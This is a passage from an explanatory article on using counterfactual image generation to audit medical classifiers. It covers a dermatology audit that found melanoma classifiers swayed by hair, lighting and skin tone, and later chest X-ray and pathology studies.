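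Casper and colleagues conclude from both studies that people can find patch and natural-feature trojans with current tools, but that style trojans remain hard to find. They leave open whether the tools fail to reproduce styles or people fail to recognise them. Most of the tools generate or select small pictures of things, which may be a poor way to show a texture that covers a whole photograph.

### Dermatologists and skin-cancer classifiers

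In real models, nobody knows the flaws beforehand. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues looked for them in five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, 2023). Two came from smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm reproduces a classifier from a well-known academic study, and SIIM-ISIC imitates the winner of a 2020 competition. ModelDerm is an academic classifier whose later version gained approval for use in Europe. The study later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

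The audit used counterfactual explanations rather than adversarial examples, and worked as follows:

1. For each classifier, the researchers trained image generators to alter a photograph of a lesion so that the classifier's answer changed, while keeping the result realistic and close to the original. They penalised changes that had no effect on the classifier.
2. From each photograph, a generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant.
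3. Two dermatologists independently examined these pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. They said which one looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed in their own words.
4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared across thousands of pictures, and in which direction.

Comparing two generated versions is a sensible precaution. If a generator always blurs hair a little, the blur appears in both, so the dermatologists won't mistake it for something the classifier uses.

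Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and it usually pushed the answer towards "malignant", as it would for a doctor. But the dermatologists also found influences they could not justify medically. Some classifiers responded to hair or the texture of the surrounding skin. Scanoma called one harmless lesion malignant partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. A pinker background, which the researchers attribute to lighting or camera settings, pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant".

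DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the effect of pinkness without a generator by using a program to shift the colours of 20,260 real photographs and recording how each classifier's output changed. Pinker photographs looked more benign to DeepDerm and more malignant to Scanoma, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is the same kind of check as the traffic light beside the bee, but on thousands of photographs instead of a few chosen ones. It shows that lighting affects the classifiers, but it doesn't measure how many patients would get a different diagnosis.

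Colour was the only influence that the researchers could test this way. They couldn't reliably add hair or skin grooves to a photograph while leaving everything else the same, so the other findings depend on the generator and on the two readers. One of the researchers, Roxana Daneshjou, explains in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier could learn to associate hair with cancer if many of the melanomas in its training set happened to be on hairy skin. In the audit, hair usually went with "benign" in close-up images taken through a dermatoscope, but could go with "malignant" in ordinary photographs.

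A potentially more serious finding is that, in ordinary photographs, darker background skin was the second most common difference and consistently went with "malignant". The effect was most prominent in SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. A classifier might be treating dark skin itself as a sign of cancer or responding to shadows and exposure, and the generated pictures don't show which. Photographing the same patients under different lighting would help distinguish these explanations.

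The audit also measured how often the dermatologists agreed with each classifier about which picture in a pair looked more malignant. They usually did, but their agreement with ModelDerm on dermatoscope images was below chance, so a dermatologist who expected it to share their judgement would often have predicted its answer wrongly. Closer agreement with dermatologists did not necessarily mean a more accurate classifier. Scanoma agreed with them most, but other classifiers were more accurate.

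This result depended on medical knowledge. Almost anyone could notice that one picture has more hair, but it takes someone with intuitions about the task to say that hair is a poor reason for a diagnosis, as the theorem of Chen, Feng and colleagues would suggest. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that the approach can miss patterns people don't recognise and that it doesn't fully describe the decision boundary. The audit also didn't include dermatologists who saw only real photographs with the classifiers' answers, so it can't show how many of the flaws they would have found from those alone.

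### Newer medical audits

DeGrave and colleagues kept their images realistic so that the findings would apply to real patients. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that an audit doesn't need realistic images. Its method takes an image that a classifier labels as healthy, finds similar images that it labels as diseased, and copies over the pixel values responsible for that label until the classifier labels the original as diseased too. The result need not look like any real disease, since the aim is to find what the classifier treats as evidence. This brings medical counterfactuals closer to ordinary adversarial examples, which a doctor may find difficult to interpret.

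Another way to check a generated picture is to show it to other models. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* alters images of tumour tissue to change a classifier's estimate of microsatellite instability, a genetic feature. Three separately trained classifiers shifted their estimates in the same direction, so the edits do more than exploit a quirk of one network. But all three learned from the same collection of tissue images, so they could share a shortcut.

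*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) again tests flaws that are known in advance. The researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, on training sets in which the diagnosis was linked to the view from which the X-ray was taken. They set this misleading link at ten strengths, from 0.50 to 0.95. Then they generated a version of every test image with the view changed, and compared the classifier's answer for it with its answers for the original and for a control image made without a generator.

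The paired images revealed a reliance on the view that accuracy scores had not. When the researchers added such images to the training data, the classifiers relied less on the view and detected fluid just as well. This supports using generated images to confirm and fix a suspected shortcut, but the researchers already knew which shortcut to test, and a program compared the classifiers' answers. A radiologist who saw the same pairs without being told about the view might not have identified it as the problem.
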